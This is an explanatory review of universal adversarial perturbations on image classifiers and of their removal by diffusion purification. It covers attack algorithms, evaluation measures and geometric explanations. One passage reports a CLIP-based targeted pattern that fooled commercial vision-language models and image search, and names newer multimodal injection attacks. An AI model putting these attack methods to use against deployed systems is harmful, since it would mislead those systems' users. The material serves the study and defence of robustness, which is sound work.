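# Universal adversarial perturbations on images and their removal by diffusion denoising

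## Universal perturbations, image purifiers and the terms used to test them

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's label for most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used 10,000 photographs to compute such a pattern for CaffeNet, an image-recognition network of that period. They limited the change in each pixel value to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer hardly notices. When they added the pattern to 50,000 photographs not used to compute it, CaffeNet's label changed for 93.3% of them. For five other networks, each with its own pattern, the share was between 77.8% and 93.7%.

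An image purifier alters every image before it reaches the classifier, in order to remove adversarial changes. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then uses a generative model to clean up the result, without retraining the classifier. Published tests differ in what they count as success and in how much the attacker knows, so there is no simple answer to whether it works against UAPs.

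### One pattern and the boundaries between labels

A classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label; its prediction is the label with the highest score. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of the results in this field, has 1,000 labels. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions of constant label, and a decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet. An adversarial change moves the point across a boundary while the picture still looks the same to a person. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, that the shortest such change is perpendicular to the nearest boundary. Finding a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is harder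 because the same change must move most images across whatever boundary lies near each of them.

To find a good direction, attackers use the gradient, which lists how much a tiny increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the classifier's error. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it. Small steps in the direction that raises the error soon produce a wrong answer, and methods for finding UAPs apply the same idea to many images at once.

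The formal definition has two conditions. Write $\hat k(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, $\mu$ for the distribution from which the images come, and $v$ for the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for a $v$ such that

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The number $\xi$ is the perturbation budget. With $p=\infty$ it limits the largest change to any pixel value (10 in the case above); with $p=2$ it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which they set to 2,000 where an average photograph has a length of about 50,000. The number $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their label, so a pattern that changes 93.3% of labels meets the condition for any $\delta$ down to 0.067. (Many later papers use $\delta$ for the pattern itself and $\epsilon$ for the budget, and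 rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which turns 10 into 10/255.)

This definition does not use the true label. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog and the pattern changes the label to "cat", the attack still counts as a success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that many papers require the classifier to have labelled the original image correctly, while some accept any change of label. The difference matters a good deal once a purifier is added.

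Three other kinds of change are easy to confuse with a UAP. One is an image-specific perturbation, a small change that the attacker computes afresh for each image. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) stresses that the attacker needs the exact image to do this. An attacker with a UAP can have the pattern ready before the image exists, and then only has to add it to the image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their UAP, with a Euclidean length of 2,000, changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random vectors of the same length changed only 10%. They estimated that random noise would have to be about ten times as long to push a typical photograph over a decision boundary.

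Finally, a visible patch can change pixels by any amount but only within one small region, whereas a UAP faintly alters the whole image. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes an attack confined to 1/196 of the input. Patches suit attacks on physical objects, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes an adversary who sticks them on roadside infrastructure.

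### What a diffusion purifier does

A diffusion model is a generative model that produces new images resembling those in its training set. To train one, a developer adds Gaussian noise (a random number from a bell curve for each pixel value) to a clean image at a randomly chosen strength, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts well which part of the noisy image is noise. To generate an image, the user starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly to remove a little of it at a time.

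Purification uses only the last part of that process. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which is now the standard form. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image up to a chosen level $t^*$, on a scale where 0 is the untouched image and 1 is almost pure noise. It then denoises the image step by step back to 0 and passes the result to the classifier. For ImageNet, the paper sets $t^*$ to 0.15. The added noise is meant to drown out the faint pattern, and the denoiser, which was trained on ordinary images, is meant to fill in ordinary detail.

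DiffPure treats clean and attacked images alike, destroying fine detail in both and generating a plausible replacement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression changed clean images little, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. Sometimes those changes move an image into another class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this purification error, where denoising starts with a noisy picture of one thing and ends with a clean picture of something else. Stronger noise makes this error more likely.

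The outcome also varies between runs because each run draws new noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports wrong predictions, in tests of a diffusion purifier, on images that the classifier otherwise got right.

### The measures, on a batch of 100 photographs

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 76 of 100 photographs correctly. An attacker adds a UAP intended to make the classifier label every photograph "toaster". The defender's purifier removes the pattern completely, so its output for each photograph is the same whether or not the pattern was added.

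| Photographs | Correct label | Label differs from the original one | Labelled "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no purifier | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| With pattern, no purifier | 9 | 90 | 60 |
| Clean, purified | 68 | 25 | 0 |
| With pattern, purified | 68 | 25 | 0 |

The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern. Without the purifier it is 90%. With the purifier it is still 25%, measured against the labels of the untouched photographs, even though we assume the purifier removes the pattern completely. The purifier therefore caused all 25 changes. It changed 11 labels from right to wrong, 3 from wrong to right, and 11 from one wrong label to another.

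The baseline label-change rate is the share of clean images whose label changes just from passing through the purifier, here also 25%. Only the amount by which the fooling ratio exceeds this baseline is evidence that the purifier failed to remove the pattern. If the ratio had been 40%, the pattern would still have had a net effect on 15 images in 100.

In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used DiffPure to purify images carrying three types of UAP, then tested them on five classifiers. The fooling ratios were between 36.0% and 41.0% in all fifteen combinations. They barely vary with the type of UAP, which is roughly what one would expect if most of the changed predictions came from the purifier rather than from UAPs that survived it. Zhang and colleagues give no rate for purified clean images,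 so the cause can't be determined from their table.

The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that receive the one label the attacker chose. It falls from 60% to 0% in the invented batch. Purification rarely inflates this rate, because an accidental label change seldom produces one particular label out of 1,000. However, a classifier can have a targeted success rate of zero and still give every image some other wrong label.

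That requires the two accuracies, which do use the true labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the classifier gets right with the defence on. Here it is 68%, so the purifier lowers accuracy by 8 points from the original 76% even without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right. The purifier raises it from 9% to 68%, which restores most of the correct answers but not all. (*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) and many other papers write "standard accuracy" for clean accuracy.) In real tests, clean accuracy depends on the noise level. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, Nie and colleagues measured 91.03% at $t^*=0.075$ and 89.02% at $t^*=0.1$. On ImageNet, they measured 67.79% with DiffPure purifying the images before a ResNet-50 classified them.

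Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget. Nie et al. and Nguyen et al. tested ImageNet purifiers against image-specific attacks with a budget of 4/255, whereas Zhang et al. made their UAPs with a budget of 10/255. At equal budgets, the best image-specific attack does at least as much damage as the best UAP, because an attacker who can choose a separate change for every image could choose the same one each time. A purifier that withstood the best image-specific attack would therefore also withstand the best UAP. This inference fails when the UAP has the larger budget, and real attacks only approximate the best one.

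### What the attacker knows

In the weakest case, the attacker knows nothing about the target network. They compute a pattern on their own network, called a surrogate model, and rely on transfer, which means that a pattern made for one network also works on another. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes such attacks as black-box, a term that also covers attackers who can send images to the target and see its outputs.

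An attacker may instead have the classifier's weights but not know that a purifier processes images before they reach it. Universal perturbations made this way can be very strong against the classifier alone, but they are not designed to survive the purifier's noise and denoising. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which studied programs that flag attacked images, calls this attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary". Its "perfect-knowledge adversary" has the parameters of both the network and the defence. The paper also describes an attacker who knows how the defence was built but does not have the trained copy.

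An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attack described as "white-box" is not necessarily adaptive. NIST defines white-box attacks by full knowledge of the system and includes adaptive attacks among them, but in the UAP literature the term often means only that the attacker computed the pattern on the classifier being tested. If that pattern is then passed through a purifier, the attack is white-box with respect to the classifier but was designed without knowledge of the purifier.

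Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation against blind (non-adaptive) attacks "of very limited utility". They want the attacker to know everything about how the defence works, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. They allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract, and noise drawn afresh for each image qualifies. For a diffusion purifier, the attacker therefore knows the denoising network and $t^*$, but not the particular noise that the next image will get. Attackers usually handle this randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which runs the purifier many times and averages the gradients. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs.

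Their objection is right about security claims but perhaps too sweeping for UAPs, which people can store and share. Zhang and colleagues remark that a finished pattern needs no further computation, so someone can apply it to a system they know nothing about. A test with old patterns measures useful protection against that kind of reuse, but it doesn't show that the purifier would stop someone who set out to defeat it.

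### Model-agnostic defences, and two uses of "universal"

A defence is model-agnostic if it is built without access to the classifier it protects, so it can be placed in front of any classifier. DiffPure is model-agnostic because its diffusion model is trained separately. A model-specific defence protects only the network it was built for. The best-known example is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier itself on attacked images.

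A model-agnostic purifier still needs a diffusion model trained on the kind of image it cleans, and someone has to choose $t^*$. Nie and colleagues found that the best value varied with the type of attack, so a defender who tunes $t^*$ on one classifier and one attack makes the defence depend slightly on both.

The word "universal" can describe either the attack or the defence. In "universal adversarial perturbation" it describes the attack, which uses one pattern for all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their patterns "doubly universal" because they also carry over, to some extent, from one network to another. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2023) uses the word for the defence, meaning that a single diffusion model for each collection of satellite or aerial images protects against seven kinds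 of attack. The paper also calls this mixture of attacks "universal adversarial perturbations", though it includes the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which compute a separate change for every image. A good score in such a test is evidence that the defence works against several kinds of attack, but the test does not measure what happens to one fixed pattern on thousands of different images.

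## How a single perturbation for many images is computed

The first method for computing a UAP builds the pattern up one photograph at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues begin with a blank pattern, $v=0$, and go through a training set of photographs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ in order. If the classifier already gives $x_i+v$ a different label from $x_i$, they leave the pattern as it is. Otherwise they look for the smallest extra push that takes the photograph, with the current pattern on it, over a decision boundary:

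$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat k(x_i+v+r)\neq\hat k(x_i).$$

They add this push to the pattern. The sum may exceed the budget $\xi$, so they project it back, which means replacing it with the closest pattern that fits. Under a limit of 10 per pixel value, they cut every larger change back to 10. Under a limit on Euclidean length, they shrink the whole pattern. Then they move on to the next photograph. A push chosen for one photograph can bring another back to its old label, so they may need several passes. They stop when the share of training photographs with a changed label reaches the target, $1-\delta$.

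The exact smallest push is hard to find for a deep network. The authors use an approximation called DeepFool, which treats each boundary near the photograph as flat. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, write out the step. If $c$ is the current label and $f_k$ the score of label $k$, the distance to the boundary with $k$ is roughly

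$$\frac{|f_k-f_c|}{\|\nabla f_k-\nabla f_c\|_2},$$

with scores and gradients taken at $x_i+v$. The push goes straight towards the nearest of these boundaries. If a rival label trails by 2 points, say, and the gap closes by 0.5 for each unit of movement, the boundary is about 4 units away.

With ten training photographs per class and a budget of 10/255, this procedure produced held-out fooling ratios from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, with GoogLeNet at 78.9% and ResNet-152 at 84.0%. On every network, the held-out ratio was within two points of the training ratio, so the patterns had hardly overfitted. Limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length instead gave ratios from 82.0% to 90.3%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried only 500 training photographs, fewer than one per class, and the resulting pattern still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on held-out photographs.

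The algorithm searches for a pattern that is small enough, which is easier than finding the smallest one, so many patterns qualify. Shuffling the training photographs into five different orders produced five different patterns for GoogLeNet. They looked alike but were almost perpendicular as vectors (the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1). A defender who learned to subtract one pattern would probably gain little protection against the other four.

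### Maximising an average loss

Most later methods define one quantity for the whole training set and raise it as far as the budget allows. Zhang and colleagues trace this formulation to SPGD, a method from 2020. With $\delta$ now standing for the pattern and $\epsilon$ for the budget, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

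Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $y_i$ is the label it gives to the clean image, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is large when the classifier gives that label a low probability. The attacker draws a random mini-batch of images, averages the gradient of the loss over them, moves the pattern a small step along that average, and brings it back within the budget. Zhang and colleagues use batches of 125 and make 20 passes through 10,000 photographs, for a total of 1,600 steps. Each step reflects what 125 images have in common, whereas the original algorithm processes one image at a time. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can use the same procedure but minimise the loss for that label.

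The choice of loss noticeably affects the fooling ratio. Weng and colleagues compared six losses on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, using 20,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 10/255. For directly optimised patterns, the simplest loss worked best, with an average fooling ratio of 96.11%. It reduces the cosine similarity between the classifier's scores for the clean image and its scores for the perturbed image. The ordinary cross-entropy loss in the formula above averaged 94.21%, and a loss that drives each image towards its least likely label averaged 87.93%. Weng and colleagues attribute this last result to the least likely label lying behind the furthest boundary, while the other losses let an image cross the nearest one.

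### Generators and patterns made without the training images

Some methods train a neural network, called a generator, to produce the pattern. In GAP, from 2018, the generator takes random noise as input. The attacker scales its output to the budget, adds it to training images, and uses the classifier's loss to adjust the generator's weights instead of the pattern's pixels. NAG, from the same year, adds a second loss term that rewards the generator when two of its patterns, added to the same image, produce different internal features in the classifier. As a result, the generator can produce many different UAPs after one round of training.

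It is less clear that generators produce stronger patterns. Weng and colleagues compared direct optimisation with a generator that takes each image as input and returns a different perturbation for it. They call this universal because a single generator handles every image. The generator reached 98.95% with cross-entropy, against 94.21% for direct optimisation, but the higher figure is not evidence about the strength of UAPs as defined here, which apply one fixed pattern to all images.

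Other methods drop the requirement for the classifier's training images. Fast Feature Fool (2017) uses no images at all. The attacker feeds the pattern alone into the network and minimises

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar f^{\,i}(\delta),$$

where $\bar f^{\,i}(\delta)$ is the average activation at convolutional layer $i$. A pattern that makes all $K$ layers respond strongly should disrupt the network's response to whatever image lies underneath. Its successor, GD-UAP, adds random noise with the same mean and spread as the real training data, so the pattern has something to compete with. "Ask, Acquire and Attack" (2018) works backwards from the classifier to synthesise an image that it labels confidently for each class, and then trains a generator on those images. Jigsaw-UAP (2021) uses artificial jigsaw pictures that are locally smooth and mix coarse and fine detail, as natural photographs do.

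An attacker with access to any large photograph collection hardly needs these substitutes. Weng and colleagues repeated their tests on ImageNet classifiers using photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With the cosine loss, the result fell only from 96.11% to 95.56%. They conclude that the original training data is unnecessary. This holds for most of the losses they tried, but not for the margin loss, which widens the gap between the original label and the highest-scoring other label. With that loss, the result for directly optimised patterns dropped from 88.25% to 77.50%.

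### Varying the weights and the images

Zhang and colleagues keep the average loss but make the attacker's task harder during training. Their method, DM-UAP, starts from the idea that a pattern optimised against one fixed set of weights may exploit quirks of those weights. They therefore let the weights and the images move, within limits, to wherever the classifier does best:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),y_i\big),\quad (\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho\\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),y_i\big).$$

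Solving this separately for every image would mean storing thousands of networks, so they approximate it batch by batch. For each batch, they copy the original weights and take ten small steps that make the copy more accurate on those images. Next, they take ten steps that alter the images so that the adjusted copy recognises them more confidently. They then update the pattern against the adjusted copy and the altered images. The next batch starts again from the original weights. The limits $\rho$ and $r$ grow with each pass, so the updates become harder.

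Adjusting the weights first and then the images consistently worked better than leaving both alone, but alternating single steps between them consistently worked worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the altered images, which may no longer resemble real photographs and so distort a network that trains on them.

They also reran several older methods, including AT-UAP (2022), which varies the images but leaves the weights fixed, and SGA (2023), which combines gradients from many small batches to estimate the gradient of a large one. The table averages the fooling ratios of five networks, each attacked with a pattern computed on that same network at a budget of 10/255.

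| Method | 10,000 training photographs | 500 training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, rerun | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| GAP (generator) | 81.9% | 56.5% |
| SPGD (plain average loss) | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| SGA | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| AT-UAP | 94.7% | 86.6% |
| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 92.3% |

Another table in the paper lists averages of 95.92% for DM-UAP and 82.46% for the original algorithm, but the second figure comes from the 2016 results rather than the rerun, which did much worse. The rerun reached 55.01% on GoogLeNet, compared with 78.9% in 2016, and 15.91% with 500 photographs, compared with more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the gap, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement over the original algorithm is real. The margin over recent methods is easier to trust because they ran those methods under the same conditions. With 10,000 photographs, that margin is only about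 one point.

DM-UAP has a much clearer lead with 500 photographs. However, twenty passes through 500 photographs in batches of 125 amount to only 80 steps, so if Zhang and colleagues kept their settings unchanged, some of the older methods may have done worse because they had too few steps as well as too few photographs. DM-UAP also uses a different optimiser. Still, in their ablations, which also used 500 photographs, the version that adjusted neither weights nor images did worse than the full method.

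The price is computing time. A pattern for VGG-16 took about 2 hours 21 minutes with DM-UAP and 28 minutes with SPGD.

### Patterns that survive rotation and rescaling

All of these methods assume that the attacker can add the pattern to the image exactly as computed. Someone who puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens can't count on that, because the sticker may sit at an angle or fade in bright light. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore average over random changes to the pattern as well as over images. In simplified form they solve

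$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim T}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\ \mathcal L\big(f(x+\tau(\delta)),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation from a set $T$, such as a rotation followed by a change of scale. This is expectation over transformation with an extra average over images.

Their algorithm keeps improving the pattern on each batch until enough of its transformed copies still work. To decide how many copies to check, they use a standard statistical bound. To estimate a share to within $\psi$, with a probability of error of at most $\phi$, one needs

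$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

random copies. For $\psi=\phi=0.05$ that is 738. The guarantee requires a known probability distribution over the transformed patterns. Uniform random noise satisfies this condition, but the rotations and shifts in the main tests do not, so there the bound serves only as a guide.

These tests measure success as the share of transformed copies of the pattern that each still fool the classifier on at least 60% of the test images. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 and rotations of up to 20 degrees, no copies of a standard UAP met this threshold. Plain gradient descent on the averaged objective raised the share to 69.9%, and the full algorithm raised it to 93.2%. With rotation, shifts, shearing, scaling and brightness changes all combined, the three figures were 0.0%, 63.1% and 86.4%. Small shifts alone did less damage, and 35.9% of the standard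 UAP's copies still met the threshold.

Xu and Singh also trained a pattern on a general mixture of colour, spatial and frequency changes that left out the specific corruptions they later tested. Under each corruption, at least 58.3% of the pattern's copies passed. Under JPEG compression, 73.3% passed, compared with 3.9% for a pattern trained only on simulated fog. So an attacker may not need to know in advance which corruptions the pattern will undergo, if the training mixture is broad enough.

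All of this was digital, since the authors had no equipment to print high-resolution transparent stickers. A more basic limit for purification is that the random change is applied to the pattern before it is combined with the image, whereas a purifier acts on the two together and redraws the detail of both. Surviving JPEG in this test is therefore weak evidence that a pattern would survive a diffusion model.

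### A targeted pattern from a public model

The methods so far compute the pattern on the target classifier or on a surrogate that performs the same task. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, a method whose only surrogate is CLIP. This public model turns images and short texts into vectors in the same space, so that the vector for a photograph of a hen is close to the vector for the words "a photo of a hen". The attacker must know the target system's list of labels and have a public image collection, though its classes can be quite different from the ones the target was trained on.

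The authors turn CLIP into a stand-in classifier by comparing changes. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's encoders for images and texts, $x$ a clean public image with description $y$, $\hat x$ the same image with the pattern on it, and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. They compute

$$D_x=E_I(\hat x)-E_I(x),\qquad D_{y_t}=E_T(y_t)-E_T(y),$$

and adjust the pattern so that the change in the image vector points in the same direction as the change in the text vector. They do the same calculation for every other label on the list and push the image change away from those directions. Using differences removes peculiarities of the public collection. If all its images have a slight blue tint, for example, the tint is in both $E_I(\hat x)$ and $E_I(x)$ and roughly cancels.

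Before each comparison, the authors also randomly rotate, scale, shift and flip the perturbed image and blank out three rectangles in it. Unlike Xu and Singh, they transform the image and the pattern together. They do this to keep the pattern from relying on details that matter only to CLIP.

Xu and colleagues tested the patterns on 85 classifiers, at a budget of 32/255.

| Images under attack | Public images used | Chosen label | Average targeted success rate |
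|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ship | 96.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | bicycle | 94.52% |
| Caltech-101 | ImageNet | barrel | 85.81% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-21K, without ImageNet's own classes | hen | 67.14% |

These are strong results for a targeted attack on networks the attacker has never accessed. But 32/255 is more than three times the perturbation limit of the earlier methods. In a small study with ten volunteers, the authors found that people could largely see the patterns at that strength, though the volunteers marked only 32.7% of the images as abnormal. At 16/255 most patterns were invisible to them, but the targeted success rate on ImageNet, averaged over seven families of network, fell from 69.7% to 30.4%. The success rate also depended on the target label, averaging 23.0% at 32/255 with "Labrador retriever" in place of "hen".

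In the ablation, removing the random transformations reduced success on ImageNet to between 0.42% (VGG, down from 65.82%) and 11.52% (MobileNet, down from 85.15%). A pattern optimised on CLIP without these transformations appears to fit CLIP very closely and other models poorly. Removing the other labels from the comparison reduced success to between 13.57% and 25.02%, and replacing the differences with plain vectors lowered it by 11 to 21 percentage points.

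Xu and colleagues also submitted 100 perturbed photographs to several commercial services, at 16/255 and again with "hen" as the target. The attack succeeded on 80% of images for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. These rates include answers that named a hen alongside the true object, but exclude those that recognised the hen as an unnatural overlay, as GPT-4o did in 24% of cases. The models named only the hen in 52%, 34% and 16% of cases, respectively. For image search, Xu and colleagues also counted visually similar objects and related classes such as other birds as successes, and the rates ranged from 53% (Google) to 84% (Baidu). The looser criteria probably explain part of why these rates are higher than the 30.4% on ImageNet classifiers at the same budget. Xu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies. Newer models have since replaced all three language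 models, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

Research in 2026 has moved to newer kinds of vision-language model. *LAMP* (2026) learns a UAP for models that answer questions about several images at once, and reports 70.23% success against one of them, Mantis-CLIP, with a defence in place. *VisInject* (2026) evaluates separately whether an attack disrupts the model's answer and whether it injects the attacker's own content, which the counting rules for the commercial services do not clearly separate. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that transfer is still limited in some settings, particularly when the perturbation budget is small.

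## Why one pattern works on many images and many models

A linear classifier is simple enough that one can work out exactly what a fixed pattern does to it. It computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. With two labels, say cat and dog, only the difference between the scores matters. Write it as $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with one weight in $w$ for each pixel value, and let the answer be "cat" when $g$ is positive. Adding a pattern $v$ gives

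$$g(x+v)=g(x)+w\cdot v .$$

The last term is the same for every image. If $w\cdot v=-3$, every image whose difference lay between 0 and 3 switches from cat to dog, while images already labelled dog keep that label because their difference becomes more negative. The pattern $-v$ does the reverse. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) notes that a fixed pattern can therefore change at most half the labels when the two classes are equally common.

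A faint pattern can still produce a large shift in the score. If the attacker gives each pixel change the same sign as its weight, all 150,528 changes add up, whereas changes with random signs mostly cancel. When the weights are similar in size, the matched pattern shifts the score about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$ times as much as a typical random one.

With 1,000 labels, the limit of one half no longer applies. Each score becomes $f_k(x)+w_k\cdot v$, so the pattern adds a bonus to each label's score that is the same for every image. Suppose the bonus is 12 for "toaster" and at most 2 for any other label. The classifier then labels as "toaster" every photograph on which "toaster" trailed the leading label by less than 10 points. A strong enough pattern would relabel everything except the photographs that the classifier already labelled "toaster", about one in a thousand if the classes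 are balanced.

Deep networks behave rather like this. In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a UAP to GoogLeNet's inputs and recorded the new label that most images of each class received. They drew an arrow from each class to that label. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in a cluster led to a single "dominant" label. Their algorithm doesn't target a particular label, and they suspect that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. The linear model suggests a complementary reason, since a pattern that gives several labels similar bonuses would send different images to different labels among these.

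### Boundary directions that many images share

A deep network's boundaries are not flat, and they face different ways near different photographs. If those orientations were unrelated, the best universal pattern would have to be about as long as random noise. To find out how closely they are related, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation $r(x)$ for each of $n$ validation photographs on CaffeNet. This vector is perpendicular (normal) to the nearest boundary. They scaled each one to length 1 and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

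$$N=\left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how closely the columns line up. The first corresponds to the direction the columns share most strongly, and each later one to the next strongest direction perpendicular to those before it. For a linear classifier with two labels, all the columns are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. CaffeNet's singular values declined quickly, whereas those of random columns decline slowly, so a few directions capture most of CaffeNet's boundary normals.

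They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 leading directions and tested it on photographs not used to find those directions. All three vectors compared have a Euclidean length of 2,000.

| Vector added to the photographs | CaffeNet labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole image space | 10% |
| Random, from the 100 leading boundary directions | 38% |
| UAP from the 2016 algorithm | 85% |

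Restricting a random vector to the shared directions thus almost quadruples its effect, without any optimisation. The computed UAP is still much more effective, which the authors attribute to their algorithm choosing one particular direction within this space. They claim only that the shared directions "partly" explain UAPs. Adding together the image-specific perturbations also did much worse than the algorithm at comparable lengths.

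The 2017 analysis states this idea as a theorem. Suppose that every image lies at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary and that all the boundary normals lie in an $m$-dimensional space. Then there is a vector of length at most $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ that changes the label of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images when either added or subtracted. For a linear classifier with $L$ labels, $m$ is $L-1$. Random noise needs a length of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so the universal vector can be shorter when there are far fewer labels than pixel values.

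The bound describes scaling more than actual sizes. For 1,000 labels and $\delta=0.1$, it is about 521, larger than $\sqrt d\approx388$. According to the paper, the flat model falls short for deep networks, whose normals typically spread over more dimensions than there are labels. These extra dimensions weaken the bound further.

### Boundaries that bend towards the images

Their alternative uses curvature. If an image lies 1 unit inside the surface of a sphere with radius 100, a step parallel to the nearest part of the surface leaves the sphere after about 14 units. If the surface were flat, the same step would never cross it. A step in the opposite direction also leaves the sphere after about 14 units, so with a curved surface the pattern works whether it is added or subtracted.

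For a universal pattern, the boundary has to bend towards many images along the same directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume a space of $m$ dimensions in which, near almost every image, all but a share $\beta$ of directions have curvature of at least $\kappa$. They prove that some vector then changes the labels of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images, with a length of at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

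The more sharply the boundary curves, the shorter the vector.

One test of the assumption used LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged the boundary's second derivatives near 100 training images. The leading directions of this average were the shared directions along which the boundary curves, and the boundary also curved as predicted near validation images. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions changed nearly 85% of the labels, at a fifth of the length random noise needs to change most labels. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the space of boundary normals changed fewer labels.

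This is the best evidence for the curvature account, because it produces UAPs from the geometry alone. But it comes from a small network and very small images. The evidence for ImageNet is more indirect. Cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary along a computed UAP are strongly curved, even though the algorithm doesn't use curvature, while cross-sections along random directions are nearly flat. The account also explains why one network has many different UAPs, because any direction in the curved space can serve as one. A network retrained to resist a few of them remains vulnerable to the others.

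### Curved directions as class features

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network has such directions because it uses them to recognise things. They searched for curved directions separately for each class and then tracked the class scores as they moved images along them. In one case, mild diamond-shaped striping made a CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog, and it had much the same effect on other images. To a good approximation, the score for a class was the sum of two parts, one depending only on how much of the direction the image contained and the other on everything else in the image. The first part is like the linear classifier's fixed bonus, except that it follows a curve and rises whether one adds or subtracts the striping.

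They also extended the geometric analysis to boundaries that bend away from the images. As they predicted, moving an image along those directions pushes it out of its class.

In their second test, Jetley and colleagues kept only the image components along the most curved directions, and several networks still classified well with relatively few directions per class. The flattest directions contributed little to classification. UAPs and two kinds of image-specific perturbation had much of their length in the same useful directions. Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence which suppresses these directions must lose accuracy.

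They illustrate this with AlexNet, a near relative of CaffeNet, by shrinking attacked photographs from 227 to 200 pixels on a side and enlarging them again. Resizing lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 57.75% to 55.80%. It also cut the share of labels changed by image-specific perturbations from 100% to 32.75%, but that share rose to 77.25% when the perturbations were made twice as long and to 94.35% when they were made five times as long. The original perturbations had an average length of only 64 and barely crossed the boundary, so almost any disturbance could undo them. A UAP of length 2,000 is about thirty times as long, so the 32.75% figure is a poor guide to how it would fare. Resizing also only discards detail, whereas a diffusion model replaces it with new detail, so the argument about lost accuracy may not apply to purification in the same way.

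### Does the pattern outweigh the photograph?

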